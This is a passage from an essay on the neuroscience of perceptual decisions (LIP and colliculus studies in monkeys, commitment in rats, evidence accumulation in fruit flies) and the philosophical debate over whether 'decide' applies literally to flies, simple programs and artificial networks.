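The weighted sum also predicted the monkeys' choices about as accurately as the running total in a simulated drift-diffusion model would. So LIP contains a strong choice signal, but that signal may play no part in producing the choice. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* by comparing LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area whose neurons respond to motion in particular directions. On the standard account, MT supplies the evidence and LIP adds it up, so monkeys should need both areas.

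They first measured how closely each area's activity was related to the choice, using trials with identical stimuli. Their measure, choice probability, is the chance that an observer shown a neuron's spike counts from two trials, one ending in each choice, could tell which was which. Guessing would give 0.5, and the average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. The difference may be partly due to timing. According to the methods section, they counted MT spikes throughout the motion but LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond window shortly before the eye movement, when the monkey may already have been planning where to look.

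The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, and used electrodes to confirm that the neurons had gone silent. Silencing MT in six sessions cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5%. Performance recovered when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the monkeys had not just become tired or inattentive. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions cut sensitivity by 3.7%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and did not bias the monkeys' choices towards either target. It also did not shift the integration weights towards early or late evidence.

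The injections into LIP did affect choices in a separate task, where monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets and neither was wrong. They chose the target on the side opposite the silenced hemisphere about 9% less often. So the drug was working, and LIP influenced where the monkeys looked when there was no evidence to weigh. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's choice signals "do not appear to be critical for computing perceptual decisions". They left open the possibility that other areas do the same work in parallel, so that LIP contributes without being necessary.

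Six years later, Jeurissen and colleagues found evidence for that possibility. They silenced a volume of LIP about one and a half times as large and tracked performance from the first trials after the injection. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and two judged which of two flashes had come first. All four became biased against the target opposite the silenced hemisphere. In sessions with a clear bias at the start, the monkeys were right only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, and 80 to 100% of the time when the other was correct. The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had nearly vanished by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

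Pooling whole sessions could easily hide an effect like this. Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and across sessions and found none, but they silenced less of LIP, so the remaining neurons might have taken over sooner. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspected that the conspicuous moving patterns in the earlier study discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence. That explanation is less convincing, because Katz and colleagues saw no impairment in two sessions with ordinary dots either.

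The monkeys' deficit is also open to interpretation. They became biased, but their sensitivity did not fall consistently. A monkey that undervalued everything on one side of space would be biased too, even if it added up the evidence perfectly. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the intact LIP in the other hemisphere carries evidence for both options, so damage to half of an accumulator should also cause a bias. Their experiment establishes that LIP affects these choices, but not that it does so by accumulating evidence.

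Stimulating neurons raises a similar difficulty. Both teams discuss an earlier experiment in which weak electrical stimulation of LIP neurons made monkeys slightly more likely to choose the target in those neurons' response field and changed their response times. Jeurissen and colleagues report that the changes were consistent with an altered decision variable. Katz and colleagues object that the current can spread along nerve fibres to connected areas, so those areas may have caused the effect.

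### Choice signals across the brain

Monkeys can manage without LIP, so other areas can probably do its job, and several carry similar signals. *Evidence accumulation occurs locally in the parietal cortex* notes that activity also ramps up in the prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the superior colliculus, so LIP might receive a total computed elsewhere. The paper argues against this because an area that merely inherited the total would be unlikely to show the earlier stages of the calculation. Brain imaging hints at which areas compensate when LIP is silenced. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports that several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres became more active when monkeys with a silenced LIP chose the neglected side.

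The signals are even more widespread in mice. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) recorded across the brain while mice reported changes in an ambiguous visual display. Once the mice had learned the task, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated evidence, and these groups drove the activity that prepares a movement.

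If most areas carry a choice signal, finding one in a given area is weak evidence that the area makes the choice. Some of the signals may reflect movement or preparation for it. An animal that is starting to favour an answer may also shift its posture or begin to prepare a response, and neurons that track the movement will then predict the answer. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, used video of mice performing a decision task to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons. They found movement signals in many areas, with the strongest in those closest to the control of muscles. *Sequential sensory and decision processing in posterior parietal cortex* similarly argues that preparation for the eye movement probably explains much of the ramp in LIP.

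Silencing many areas in turn can separate their contributions to some extent. In *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex*, researchers briefly silenced seven cortical areas in mice that were judging whether more towers had appeared on their left or their right. Silencing each area affected the decisions, but different areas reduced the influence of evidence from different stretches of the recent past. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) silenced a frontal and a parietal area in rats, both of which carry accumulation signals. Silencing the parietal area did not impair the rats' decisions, a result that Katz and colleagues cite as matching their own. The frontal area, the frontal orienting fields, appears to be necessary.

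Showing that some activity makes a decision, and does not merely resemble the decision variable, therefore requires an intervention. But interventions can mislead too. As Jeurissen and colleagues note, an animal may compensate for the loss of an area it normally uses, which makes the area seem unnecessary. The animal may also fail because silencing one area disrupts another that makes the decision, and the silenced area then seems more important than it is.

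### What ends the accumulation

Ramping activity is compatible with many stopping rules, or with none. If the experimenter ends the trial after a second, a running total can grow throughout without ever reaching a threshold. Activity in LIP reaches a common level before an eye movement, which suggests a threshold, but that level might instead be tied to launching the movement.

Stine and colleagues looked for the threshold outside LIP, in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives signals from LIP and helps to launch eye movements. Activity in the two areas looks similar when averaged over trials, but recording from both at once showed that it differs on single trials. Activity in LIP drifted and wandered, while activity in the colliculus came in bursts, the largest of which began about 150 milliseconds before the eye movement. About one trial in ten also had a smaller burst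 that no eye movement followed. These smaller bursts tended to coincide with sudden rises in LIP activity. Stine and colleagues proposed that the colliculus applies the threshold and bursts when the signal from LIP exceeds it.

They tested the proposal by injecting muscimol into the colliculus on one side. If that raised the threshold for one of the two targets, monkeys should choose that target less often and take longer when they did choose it. They should also become more sensitive to the motion, because they would collect more evidence before answering. This last prediction is the strongest test, because damage to a brain area rarely improves performance. All three predictions held. In the fitted model, the threshold for the affected target rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after an injection of salt water. The model also needed a constant push away from that target, so the higher threshold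 did not explain the whole effect.

Response times and choices alone would leave room for other explanations, as they did when teams of experts tried to infer caution from behaviour, so it helps that the researchers also recorded from LIP. With the colliculus silenced, LIP activity built up for longer, and just before the eye movement it was 28% higher than before the injection. Accumulation continued past its usual end point, as expected if the drug had disrupted a threshold downstream of LIP.

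The rule for ending a decision may be more complicated than a fixed level of firing. A high rate in LIP followed by a sudden rise predicted the end of a decision better than the rate alone. LIP is probably not the only source of the accumulated total, because Katz's monkeys performed well with part of it silenced. But the evidence for a threshold now comes from an injection in one brain area that changed where the ramp in another area stopped, rather than from the shape of a ramp.

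### When later evidence stops counting

In these experiments the monkey moved its eyes as soon as it was ready, so reaching the threshold and starting the movement were nearly simultaneous. To study commitment separately from movement, Zylberberg and Shadlen (*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, 2026) trained monkeys to signal that they had finished deciding by looking at a neutral target, and to reveal their chosen direction only later. Luo, Kim and colleagues (*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, 2025) instead tried to find the moment of commitment in the neural activity of rats that had to wait before responding.

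Each rat put its nose in a central port and heard two streams of clicks, one from the left and one from the right. The streams lasted between 0.2 and 1 second, and the clicks came at random times, averaging 40 per second in total. The rat then earned a drop of water if it turned to the side with more clicks. On the easiest trials, one side averaged 39 clicks per second and the other averaged 1. On the hardest, the averages were 26 and 14. Clicks have an advantage over dots because the researcher knows exactly when each piece of evidence arrived and can compare brain activity just after a click with activity in the gaps between clicks.

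Luo and colleagues recorded from six connected regions of the frontal cortex and striatum in 12 rats, with an average of 318 neurons per probe in each session. They then trained a neural network to summarise the activity as a point z that moves through a space of a few dimensions:

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

Here u stands for the clicks. F(z, 0) describes how the activity would move without clicks, and F(z, u) − F(z, 0) is what a click adds to that movement. The method has no built-in threshold and did not use the rats' choices.

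Two dimensions were enough to capture the activity well. At first, the clicks drove most of the change in z, which moved one way for left clicks and the other way for right clicks. Later, the clicks had little effect, and internal dynamics moved z in a direction nearly at right angles to the first. In earlier theories, the total builds up along the same line that leads to the final choice. A version of the method restricted to those theories fitted the recordings less well.

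The change resembled the moment when a drift-diffusion process reaches its threshold and stops responding to evidence. To find when it happened on each trial, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model. The model adds up the clicks in a single total, which stays fixed once it reaches +B or −B. Each neuron has one weight linking its firing to the total before the threshold is reached and another for afterwards, and all the neurons switch weights at the same time. The researchers took commitment to occur when the model's probability that the total had reached a threshold rose above 0.8.

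They could find such a moment in about 35% of trials. Its timing varied widely relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, which sometimes came more than a second later. So the change was neither a reaction to the sound nor the start of the turn.

If the rat has committed to a choice, later clicks should not affect it. Luo and colleagues tested this on the 9,397 trials, out of 55,057, in which the estimated moment of commitment fell at least 0.2 seconds from both the start and the end of the clicks. They aligned the trials to that moment and measured the integration weights before and after it. Clicks before the moment influenced the choice, and the influence of later clicks dropped abruptly to about zero. When the researchers aligned the trials to the start of the clicks instead, the weights formed a smooth curve with no abrupt drop, just as steps that occur at different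 times average into a ramp.

Luo and colleagues tested for commitment by looking for the moment when evidence stops affecting the decision. A signal that predicts the choice is not enough to show commitment, because an observer can often predict a choice that is still reversible. Consistent with their interpretation, the rats were less accurate on trials where no such moment could be found, and the moment was easier to find when the evidence was strong.

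However, the check is not fully independent of the model, because the estimate of the moment of commitment used the clicks and the rat's choice as well as the spikes. If most of the early clicks on a trial came from the right, most of the late ones came from the left, and the rat went right, a model that assumes commitment will tend to place it before the late clicks, because that explains why they had no effect. Some of the drop may therefore come from the way the researchers estimated the moment. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the clicks and the choice alone gave only a vague estimate of the timing, and adding the spikes made it far more precise.

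The simpler model also makes the debate over whether neurons ramp or step seem less important. A neuron with equal weights before and after the threshold ramps up and levels off. One with a weight only afterwards appears to step, and one with a weight only beforehand rises and then declines. Luo and colleagues sorted neurons this way and found 1,116 about equally involved in both phases, 1,529 more involved in accumulation and 414 more involved in commitment. Ramping and stepping neurons can therefore belong to the same process, and neither kind alone is enough to tell when the choice became final.

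Silencing experiments indicate that rats need at least three of the recorded regions for this task, but they don't show that the decision depends on the sudden change in those regions' activity. Luo and colleagues suggest that a signal from the midbrain may trigger the change. If so, the commitment could begin in the midbrain, and the frontal cortex could be following it. To test whether the change itself commits the rat, researchers would have to induce it early and check whether the remaining clicks still affect the rat's choice.

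## Whether a shared model justifies a shared word

Hardly anyone objects when neuroscientists say that a monkey or a rat decides which way to turn. People pay more attention to the word "decides" when the same model fits an animal they don't usually credit with decisions. Philosophers have argued at length about one such animal, the fruit fly.

### Flies choosing between smells

DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck (2014), in *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila*, trained flies to avoid one strength of a smell, then tested whether they could tell it from another. Groschner, Chan Wah Hak and colleagues (2018), in *Dendritic Integration of Sensory Evidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, describe the task. The training pairs the smell with electric shocks to the feet. Each fly then walks along a narrow chamber with a different concentration flowing in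 from each end. The two streams meet in a zone 7 millimetres wide, and the time the fly spends there counts as its reaction time. The choice is easy when one concentration is a tenth of the other and hard when it is nine tenths.

The closer the two concentrations were, the longer the flies took and the more mistakes they made, in quantitative agreement with the drift-diffusion model. Flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer than normal flies, especially over hard choices, but were no more accurate. Suppressing the gene in one small group of neurons had the same effect. The University of Oxford announced in a press release, *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act* (2014), that flies "think" before they act. DasGupta and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the process "bears the behavioral signature of evidence accumulation".

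Later experiments appear to have found the accumulation itself. Groschner and colleagues recorded from these neurons, of which a fly has about 160. Each incoming signal raised a neuron's voltage slightly, and between 4 and 30 of them together raised it enough for the neuron to fire. The average time to the first spike predicted how long the flies took to choose, once the researchers had subtracted the time spent walking. In the mutants, each signal raised the voltage by less and faded sooner.

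The recordings also helped to choose between two descriptions of the mutants' behaviour that the model cannot distinguish. If the threshold is assumed to be the same in all flies, the mutants' behaviour fits a lower drift rate and less noise. Because the scale of the parameters is arbitrary, the same behaviour also fits normal noise, a lower drift rate and a higher threshold, which in a person would suggest caution. But the mutants' neurons fired at the same voltage as other flies' neurons, so the cells showed no sign of a higher threshold.

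Wong, Talbot and Miesenböck (2023), in *Transient photocurrents in a subthreshold evidence accumulator accelerate perceptual decisions*, changed the running total directly by making the neurons sensitive to light and shining a red light for 25 milliseconds as each fly entered the zone. At the settings meant to leave the neurons short of firing, the flash raised the voltage by 1 to 4 millivolts, while firing takes a rise of about 10. The flies chose faster, particularly when the choice was hard, and were slightly less accurate, as the model predicts if the total starts higher. The same light had no effect when a different group of neurons was light-sensitive.

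Flies therefore pass the kind of test that was hard to carry out in monkeys. They have a mechanism like the one in the model, so if "decide" is the wrong word for what they do, it must be wrong for some other reason.

### Figdor's argument

The philosopher Carrie Figdor made the fly study one of the two main cases in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018); the other is a model of learning that scientists have applied to single neurons. Figdor, in *2. The Evidence*, a blog post about the book, gives the core of her argument, which goes roughly like this:

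1. Psychologists developed the drift-diffusion model to describe people making simple choices between two options.
2. A model consists of equations and an interpretation, which specifies what the symbols stand for. Here they stand for such things as evidence, a threshold and a decision.
3. Scientists can try a model on a new kind of thing, but they cannot make the data fit. The data from fruit flies do fit.
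4. The fit is strong evidence, though not conclusive, that flies have the capacity that the model describes in people.
5. Interpreting the symbols in the same way for people and flies explains both cases more simply than giving them two meanings.
6. Unless someone finds a good reason to treat people differently, "decide" is best read as referring to the same thing in both cases.

She calls this position Literalism. On this view, scientists use the word literally when they apply it to a new kind of thing, and it has the same reference as it does for people.

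The argument is appealing partly because a fly doesn't have to look like us for the data to fit. People easily see indecision in a dog hovering at a door, but would probably miss it in something very small or slow. Figdor also compares her reasoning to a familiar argument about other people. I know that my own behaviour comes from mental states, and other people behave much as I do, so the simplest explanation is that they have mental states too. She thinks anyone who accepts that argument should either accept the one about flies or explain the difference.

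Figdor writes in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that literalism does not require the statements about flies to be true. If the research turned out to be bad science, "flies decide" would be literal but false. Someone who points at pyrite and says "that's gold" is likewise using the word literally, but is mistaken. Figdor also does not define deciding, as she told a reader of her blog. She expects science to work out what the word refers to, as chemistry did for gold long after the word came into use. Still, step 4 of her argument offers the fit as evidence that flies have the capacity.

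One of her own examples makes steps 4 and 5 look weaker. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe how numbers of predators and prey rise and fall together. Scientists first applied them to sharks and cod in the Adriatic, and later to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs. Foxes are predators, as sharks are, but nobody thinks that wages eat jobs or that jobs eat wages, so the predator-prey interpretation did not carry over to the economy with the equations. A good fit therefore can't be enough to show whether the interpretation carries over, and for flies the argument must rely on the fact that biologists went on writing about evidence and decisions.

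### Nonsense, metaphor and technical use

In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, Figdor (2017) had already argued that a literal reading should be the default. In much of the book, she tries to show that nobody has given a good reason to abandon that default. García Rodríguez (2020) reviews her case against three rival readings in *Cognition beyond the human domain*.

Figdor attributes the nonsense view to Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker. On this view, scientists who say that neurons prefer or decide break the rules that give these words meaning, for instance by applying them to parts of an animal instead of the whole. She replies that this objection relies on old rules, because fitting a mathematical model is now one way scientists determine whether a psychological word applies.

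On the metaphor view, the sentences mean something, but scientists don't intend them literally. Figdor considers this one of the weakest alternatives. In a note added to Schwitzgebel's *Do Neurons Literally Have Preferences?* (2015), she asks who ever thought that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were using a metaphor when they reported, in a famous study of vision, that a cell preferred slits of a certain width and orientation. She argues that linguists' tests for metaphor, such as whether a sentence seems incongruous when taken literally, give no clear answer here unless one assumes from the start that the words are really about humans.

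Figdor takes technical use more seriously. On this reading, "decide" is literal for both flies and people but refers to something different in flies. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she distinguishes two versions. In the first, the word refers only to behaviour when applied to flies, and to a mental process when applied to people. Figdor accepts defining deciding as behaviour, provided that the same definition applies to people. In the second, flies have a diluted form of the human capacity. She objects that this makes humans the standard without argument. A mantis shrimp's eyes work very differently from ours, but we don't conclude that it has only a diluted form of vision.

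The mantis shrimp example also suggests a reading that Figdor leaves out. What flies do might be related to human deciding but different from it, without being a lesser version. Comparative psychologists often find that species have their own varieties of a capacity. On this reading, "decide" would refer to different capacities in people and flies. Someone who favours it would still have to show that the two capacities differ, but Figdor's complaint about ranking humans first would not apply.

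Other critics question whether psychologists use words like "decide" in their ordinary sense even for people. Smortchkova, in a review also titled *Pieces of Mind*, points out that a quantitative model of human choice is already a highly abstract version of what people do. When psychologists say that a student "decides" that the dots are moving left, they may already be using the word in a technical sense. Applying it to flies would then extend one technical use to another. This is awkward for Figdor because "decide" would have the same reference for people and flies, but not the reference it has in everyday life.

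Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, similarly argues that most such uses extend senses the words already had, possibly behaviourist ones. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post gives the good example of a neuron's "preference", which is its tuning, the fact that it fires most for certain stimuli. The commenter says that neuroscientists challenged about the word would drop it and show the graph. Another commenter remarked that one could say a weighted die has a preference for rolling a six.

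### Equations for liquids and traffic

*Why I am not a Literalist* (Drayson 2020) criticizes the inference from a good fit to a shared capacity. Equations for the flow of liquids can also predict road traffic, because flow depends on density in the same way in both, but nobody infers that traffic is a liquid. Such equations apply widely largely because they leave out what causes what in the things they describe. Some even treat a liquid as continuous, without molecules, because this makes large volumes easier to model. When the same equations fit two things, the two are alike in some respect, but it may not be the respect we were asking about.

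Figdor could reply that traffic literally flows, even though it is not a liquid. "Decide" is more like "flow", which describes something that stuff does, than like "liquid", which describes a kind of stuff. This reply works if deciding is nothing more than the pattern that the equations capture, which is what the two philosophers disagree about.

Drayson also says that the drift-diffusion model never gave us evidence that people make decisions. Psychologists assumed that they did, and built the model to learn more about how. So if the model's fit was not evidence of deciding in people, it should not be evidence of deciding in flies either. This objection seems too strong. Doctors develop a blood test on patients they already know have a disease, then use it to find the disease in others, which is legitimate as long as the test seldom comes back positive for healthy people. The problem with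 the drift-diffusion model is that it also fits things that decide nothing, such as the rise and fall of a gambler's money.

Drayson's third objection is that other models of decision-making count against attributing decisions to flies. In some step-by-step models, a person formulates a problem, identifies a goal, retrieves options from long-term memory, picks a rule for comparing them and applies it. Other models describe activity in particular brain areas, such as the lateral intraparietal area. Drayson says that nobody has successfully applied these models to flies, which lack the brain structures or the reasoning skills that the models involve. Figdor regards such models as biased because they take a "baroquely complicated human cognizer" as the standard. Drayson answers that the drift-diffusion model also began with humans, and that the step-by-step models are not limited to living things,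 since they describe computations that different kinds of hardware could carry out.

The point about brain areas is not very persuasive, because monkeys judged motion well with part of LIP silenced, and flies have their own neurons that add up input until it reaches a threshold. The point about reasoning is better, but it may rule out too much. A student who presses a key half a second after seeing some dots probably isn't retrieving options from long-term memory or choosing between decision rules. If skipping these steps means that flies don't decide, it is hard to see how the student does, yet the drift-diffusion model was developed for choices like the student's.

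Drayson also notes that Figdor sometimes uses the model to fix what "decide" refers to. If whatever fits the model decides by definition, then the fit cannot also be evidence that a fly decides, because there is no further fact for it to be evidence of. Even if flies do decide, she sees no reason to conclude that the concept has changed, since we may simply have discovered more deciders. Figdor thinks the old concept was centred on humans, but the main philosophical theories of mind were not. Functionalism, for example, notoriously allows octopuses, Martians and whole nations to share our psychological states. Drayson also cites the philosopher Ned Block's warning that a theory can go wrong by attributing mental states too freely as well as by withholding them.

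Figdor (2020) responds to Drayson, Machery and Schwitzgebel in *Why literalism is still the best game in town* and concludes that the exchange leaves Literalism even stronger. She rightly describes Schwitzgebel's comments as mainly supportive. Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Against the Mind-Package View of Minds*, argues that psychological capacities need not come together, so something might have preferences or make decisions without having feelings or any sense of where its body ends. If he is right, the possibility that flies feel nothing is no objection to saying that they decide.

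### Whether scientists had already assumed it

Figdor acknowledges in the book that "the study did not aim to show that fruit flies make decisions". The researchers assumed that flies do, and asked whether a mutation affected how they decide. García Rodríguez argues that this undermines Figdor's case. A good fit can help us understand the processes involved if we already accept that flies make decisions, but the simplicity of using one interpretation for both species does not settle whether they do.

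He illustrates this with the last human survivor in a world of automata that look and behave like people. The survivor concludes that they have minds because that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour, but they don't. The story shows that a simple explanation can be false, but so can almost any conclusion drawn from evidence. His remark about what the researchers assumed is a stronger objection.

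García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, reports Figdor's response that the comparison with other minds was only a supporting argument and that her case rests mainly on scientific practice. When scientists extend a model, she says, they assume that the new subjects are doing something of the relevant kind, and we can't reproach them for it. García Rodríguez replies that he is not reproaching the scientists. A philosopher who asks whether psychological words apply to flies cannot settle the question by pointing out that scientists assume they do.

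If biologists assume that flies decide in the same sense as people, that is good evidence of what biologists mean by "decide", and Literalism is officially a view about meaning. But it is not evidence that they are right. Defending Literalism by appeal to biologists' practice is therefore safer than defending it by appeal to the model's fit, though we learn less about flies from it.

García Rodríguez also offers an alternative, the No-Core view. All gold shares an atomic structure, but deciding may have no such core. Things might instead belong to the category by having some features from an open-ended list, such as flexible behaviour, conscious feeling, or a fit with certain mathematical models. Humans would be typical members and flies less typical ones. Figdor accepts that deciding may have no essence, but suspects that "less typical" means "diluted". García Rodríguez denies this, because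 cucumbers are less typical fruits than apples but are still fruits in the full sense.

### A program that fits perfectly

The following program, written in the language Python, is a useful test of all these positions:

```
import random
v, s, A, dt = 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.001
x = t = 0.0
while abs(x) < A:
    x += v*dt + s*random.gauss(0, dt**0.5)
    t += dt
if x > 0:
    print("right", t)
else:
    print("left", t)
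```

The loop keeps changing the total x until it reaches 1 or −1, and the program then prints a word and the time taken. The program implements the drift-diffusion model, so it fits the model perfectly apart from a tiny error from moving in discrete steps.

The program also passes tests that go beyond fit. An observer who sees x partway through a run can often predict the word. Adding a little to x at that point makes "right" more likely, much as a flash of light made flies choose sooner. Once x reaches 1, the loop ends and no further random numbers can affect the answer. Yet most people would probably deny that the program decides between right and left.

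Steps 3 to 5 of Figdor's argument apply to the program whatever anyone calls it. The data fit the model, she takes the fit to be strong evidence of the capacity, and one interpretation for both cases is simpler than two. This counts against a reply she could make, that the question does not arise because Literalism is about how to read scientists' factual claims and scientists would call this a simulation.

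In a passage that Drayson quotes, Figdor considers what to say if the model fitted a body of water. She says the fit would be "relevant scientific evidence" that the water makes decisions, but that we would have legitimate scientific reasons for denying that it does. She could say the same about the program if she can name the reasons, but several obvious ones are unavailable to her. She can't argue that the program isn't alive, because she calls the present restriction to living things "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and thinks advances in artificial intelligence may end it. She can't easily argue that the program is too simple either, because she has refused to take human complexity as the standard.

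Her best reason is that the program has no evidence. The total depends only on a number the programmer typed and a random number generator. No fact makes "right" the correct answer, so calling the runs that end in "left" errors would be arbitrary. This suits her view that a model includes an interpretation, because here the symbol for evidence stands for nothing. But if she gives this reason, she has to accept that a good fit does not establish the interpretation. Someone has to check separately what the running total responds to, as Groschner and colleagues did for flies.

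Drayson can treat the program as she treats traffic, but this becomes harder as the program improves. Suppose we replace the fixed number v with the difference between the readings of two light meters, so that the program reports which side is brighter. Now the total responds to something, and the answer can be wrong. Suppose we then add a goal, a stored list of options and several rules for comparing them, which might take fifty lines of code. The program now also fits the step-by-step models that flies failed to fit. Drayson cannot object to the hardware, since she says those models apply to any hardware that carries out the right computations.

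Drayson could accept that the longer program makes decisions. If she doesn't, she must admit that something can fit several models of decision-making without being a decision-maker, and explain what people have that the program lacks. Saying that we have always assumed people decide would not explain the difference. She could reasonably answer that fitting each model adds some evidence and that no single model is conclusive, but we would still want to know what the evidence is for.

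The No-Core view has trouble excluding even the ten-line program. García Rodríguez says that a process belongs to the category if it has some feature on the list, and fitting a mathematical model is on the list, so the program qualifies, if only as a very untypical case. He might restrict the view to living things, which are the subject of his discussion, but then being alive would be a requirement for membership, and the view was meant to avoid such requirements.

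The technical use works best, at least in the form based on Smortchkova's point. In this form, "decide" means that input favouring one option over another adds up until the total reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. By this definition, the version of the ten-line program with light meters decides, as do flies and students watching dots, but the original program does not because it has no input. The definition treats people and flies alike, so Figdor's complaint about unequal treatment does not apply. It also leaves open whether any of them decides in the everyday sense, as when a person deliberates about changing jobs.

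### What this means for artificial networks

If an artificial network's task is to judge its inputs, and its choices and response times fit the drift-diffusion model, the word "decide" suits it better than it suits the ten-line program, because the network's answers depend on its inputs and can be wrong. But to justify even the technical use of "decide", researchers would still have to find a running total and a threshold inside the network, as they did in flies.

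That a network only multiplies and adds numbers is a poor reason to deny that it makes decisions or estimates. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* considers arguments that describing a system's mechanism makes psychological explanation redundant, and judges them often too quick. Describing the fly's neurons in terms of voltages and potassium channels explained how the fly accumulated evidence, rather than showing that it didn't.

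In *How Should We Talk about the Mental States of AI Models?*, Rathkopf (2026) argues that some psychological descriptions of language models can be literally true and still mislead, because ordinary words carry assumptions about agency, stability and accountability that current systems do not support. He proposes that researchers agree on which of a word's human implications still apply when they use it for AI. For "decide", they could agree that the word implies evidence adding up to a threshold, but not that the network had reasons or that anyone can hold it to its choice.

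## What counts as a decision, and what can make one

Philosophers and scientists disagree about what "decide" implies when it is applied to people, and researchers need to know that before they can agree on which of its implications apply to a network. On some accounts, a monkey watching dots may not be deciding anything, while on others a fairly simple machine can decide.

### Forming an intention

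The philosopher Alfred Mele has one of the more demanding accounts of deciding. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* (2018), he defines deciding to do something as a momentary action of forming an intention to do it. The reasoning beforehand, which may take weeks, is not part of the decision. He also holds that people make decisions only when they are uncertain about what to do. When he unlocked his office door one morning, he intended to unlock it but had not decided to. He had no doubt about what to do, so he acquired the intention without any act of forming it.

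Much of what people do on purpose therefore involves no decision. In a survey that Mele ran with Thomas Nadelhoffer, 202 people read about a driver who presses the gas pedal when a traffic light turns green. About 97% agreed that she pressed it intentionally, though she presumably had nothing to decide. A language model that always calls a calculator when asked to multiply long numbers may also have nothing to decide. Someone could credit the model with an intention and still deny that it decided anything.

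If we apply Mele's definition to the drift-diffusion model, only the moment when the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold could be the decision. The accumulation beforehand would correspond to reasoning. Reaching the threshold would count as a decision only if it were the forming of an intention, not just the trigger for a movement.

Mele disagrees with the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet about when a decision happens. Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to report afterwards when they had become aware of wanting to. On average, electrical activity in the brain began to build up 550 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but the reported awareness came only 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain "decides" first and the person becomes aware of it later. Mele sees no good reason to date the decision to the start of the build-up, and thinks the evidence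 puts it near the time of reported awareness. The drift-diffusion model gives his caution some support, because its running total can predict a choice well while the choice could still go the other way. The same caution applies to a probe that predicts a language model's tool call before the model has written anything.

Mele also doubts that Libet's results extend to decisions like whether to accept a job offer. Libet's participants had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they picked one arbitrarily. Mele is still willing to count such picking as deciding.

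### Acting for a reason

Brembs (2024), in *What is a decision?*, recalls asking the neuroscientist John Krakauer whether people decide which foot to move first when they start walking from a standstill. Krakauer said no, because "decisions happen for reasons". Brembs, a neurobiologist, thinks that choices without reasons may be better examples of decisions. He describes animals whose reasons for acting seem obvious until one looks at their neurons.

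A decision requires at least two real options, and an animal that appears to weigh two may have only one. A male fruit fly in the early stages of courtship breaks off when a looming shape suggests a predator, but when mating is close, the same shape no longer interrupts him. This is because, as the courtship proceeds, a group of neurons that release dopamine becomes steadily more active and inhibits the visual neurons that respond to the threat. Similarly, a leech normally swims away from a firm touch, but not while it is feeding, because feeding releases serotonin, which blocks the output of its touch-sensitive neurons. Brembs thinks an animal in this state may only be responding to the one stimulus that still gets through. He compares this to choosing between a full glass of wine and an empty one, rather than between red and white.

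This argument is more convincing for the leech than for the fly. Even the strongest touch does not make a feeding leech swim away, so nothing suggests that its nervous system weighs touch against food. In the fly, the inhibition grows as courtship progresses. This could be how the fly's brain weighs mating against danger, since every decision ends with one option losing its influence. To find out whether the fly had two options, researchers could test whether it still responds to a more alarming shape when it no longer responds to an ordinary one.

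The examples that Brembs prefers have a different weakness, which is that having two open options is not enough for a decision. A fly tethered at the centre of a ping-pong ball keeps making different flight manoeuvres with nothing to respond to. A leech's nervous system, isolated in a dish, starts and stops producing the pattern for swimming. In each case both outcomes are possible, and nothing outside the animal determines which one occurs. The same is true of the ten-line program that adds random numbers to a total until it prints "right" or "left".

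Krakauer's requirement is ambiguous. Biologists can give a reason for the fly's behaviour by explaining why evolution favoured it, but the fly need not be aware of that reason or act on it. Flies and leeches make decisions if such reasons are enough. But if the creature itself must treat something as a reason, even the monkeys are a difficult case. When the dots favour neither side, nothing justifies looking left, although the monkey may treat a chance run of leftward movement as a reason to do so.

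### Policies for noisy evidence

*The Neurobiology of Decision-Making and Responsibility* (Shadlen and Roskies, 2012) takes a middle position. It defines a decision as "a commitment to a proposition or plan", which covers both a monkey's eye movement and a person's acceptance of a job. It doesn't claim that the monkey is morally responsible for its choice, only that both decisions involve the same elements: evidence, prior knowledge about the options, expected rewards and penalties, and the disadvantage of taking longer. Shadlen and Kiani (2013) suggest more broadly that the mechanisms behind the speed, accuracy and confidence of monkeys' perceptual decisions reveal principles of cognition in general.

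Shadlen and Roskies link responsibility to what they call policies, which govern how an agent decides, such as how much accuracy it gives up for speed. In the dot task, the policy might be to answer "right" once the neurons that respond most to rightward motion have produced about six more spikes each than those that respond most to leftward motion. Another agent might wait for a bigger difference, so two agents can see the same dots and choose differently because of something about the agents themselves.

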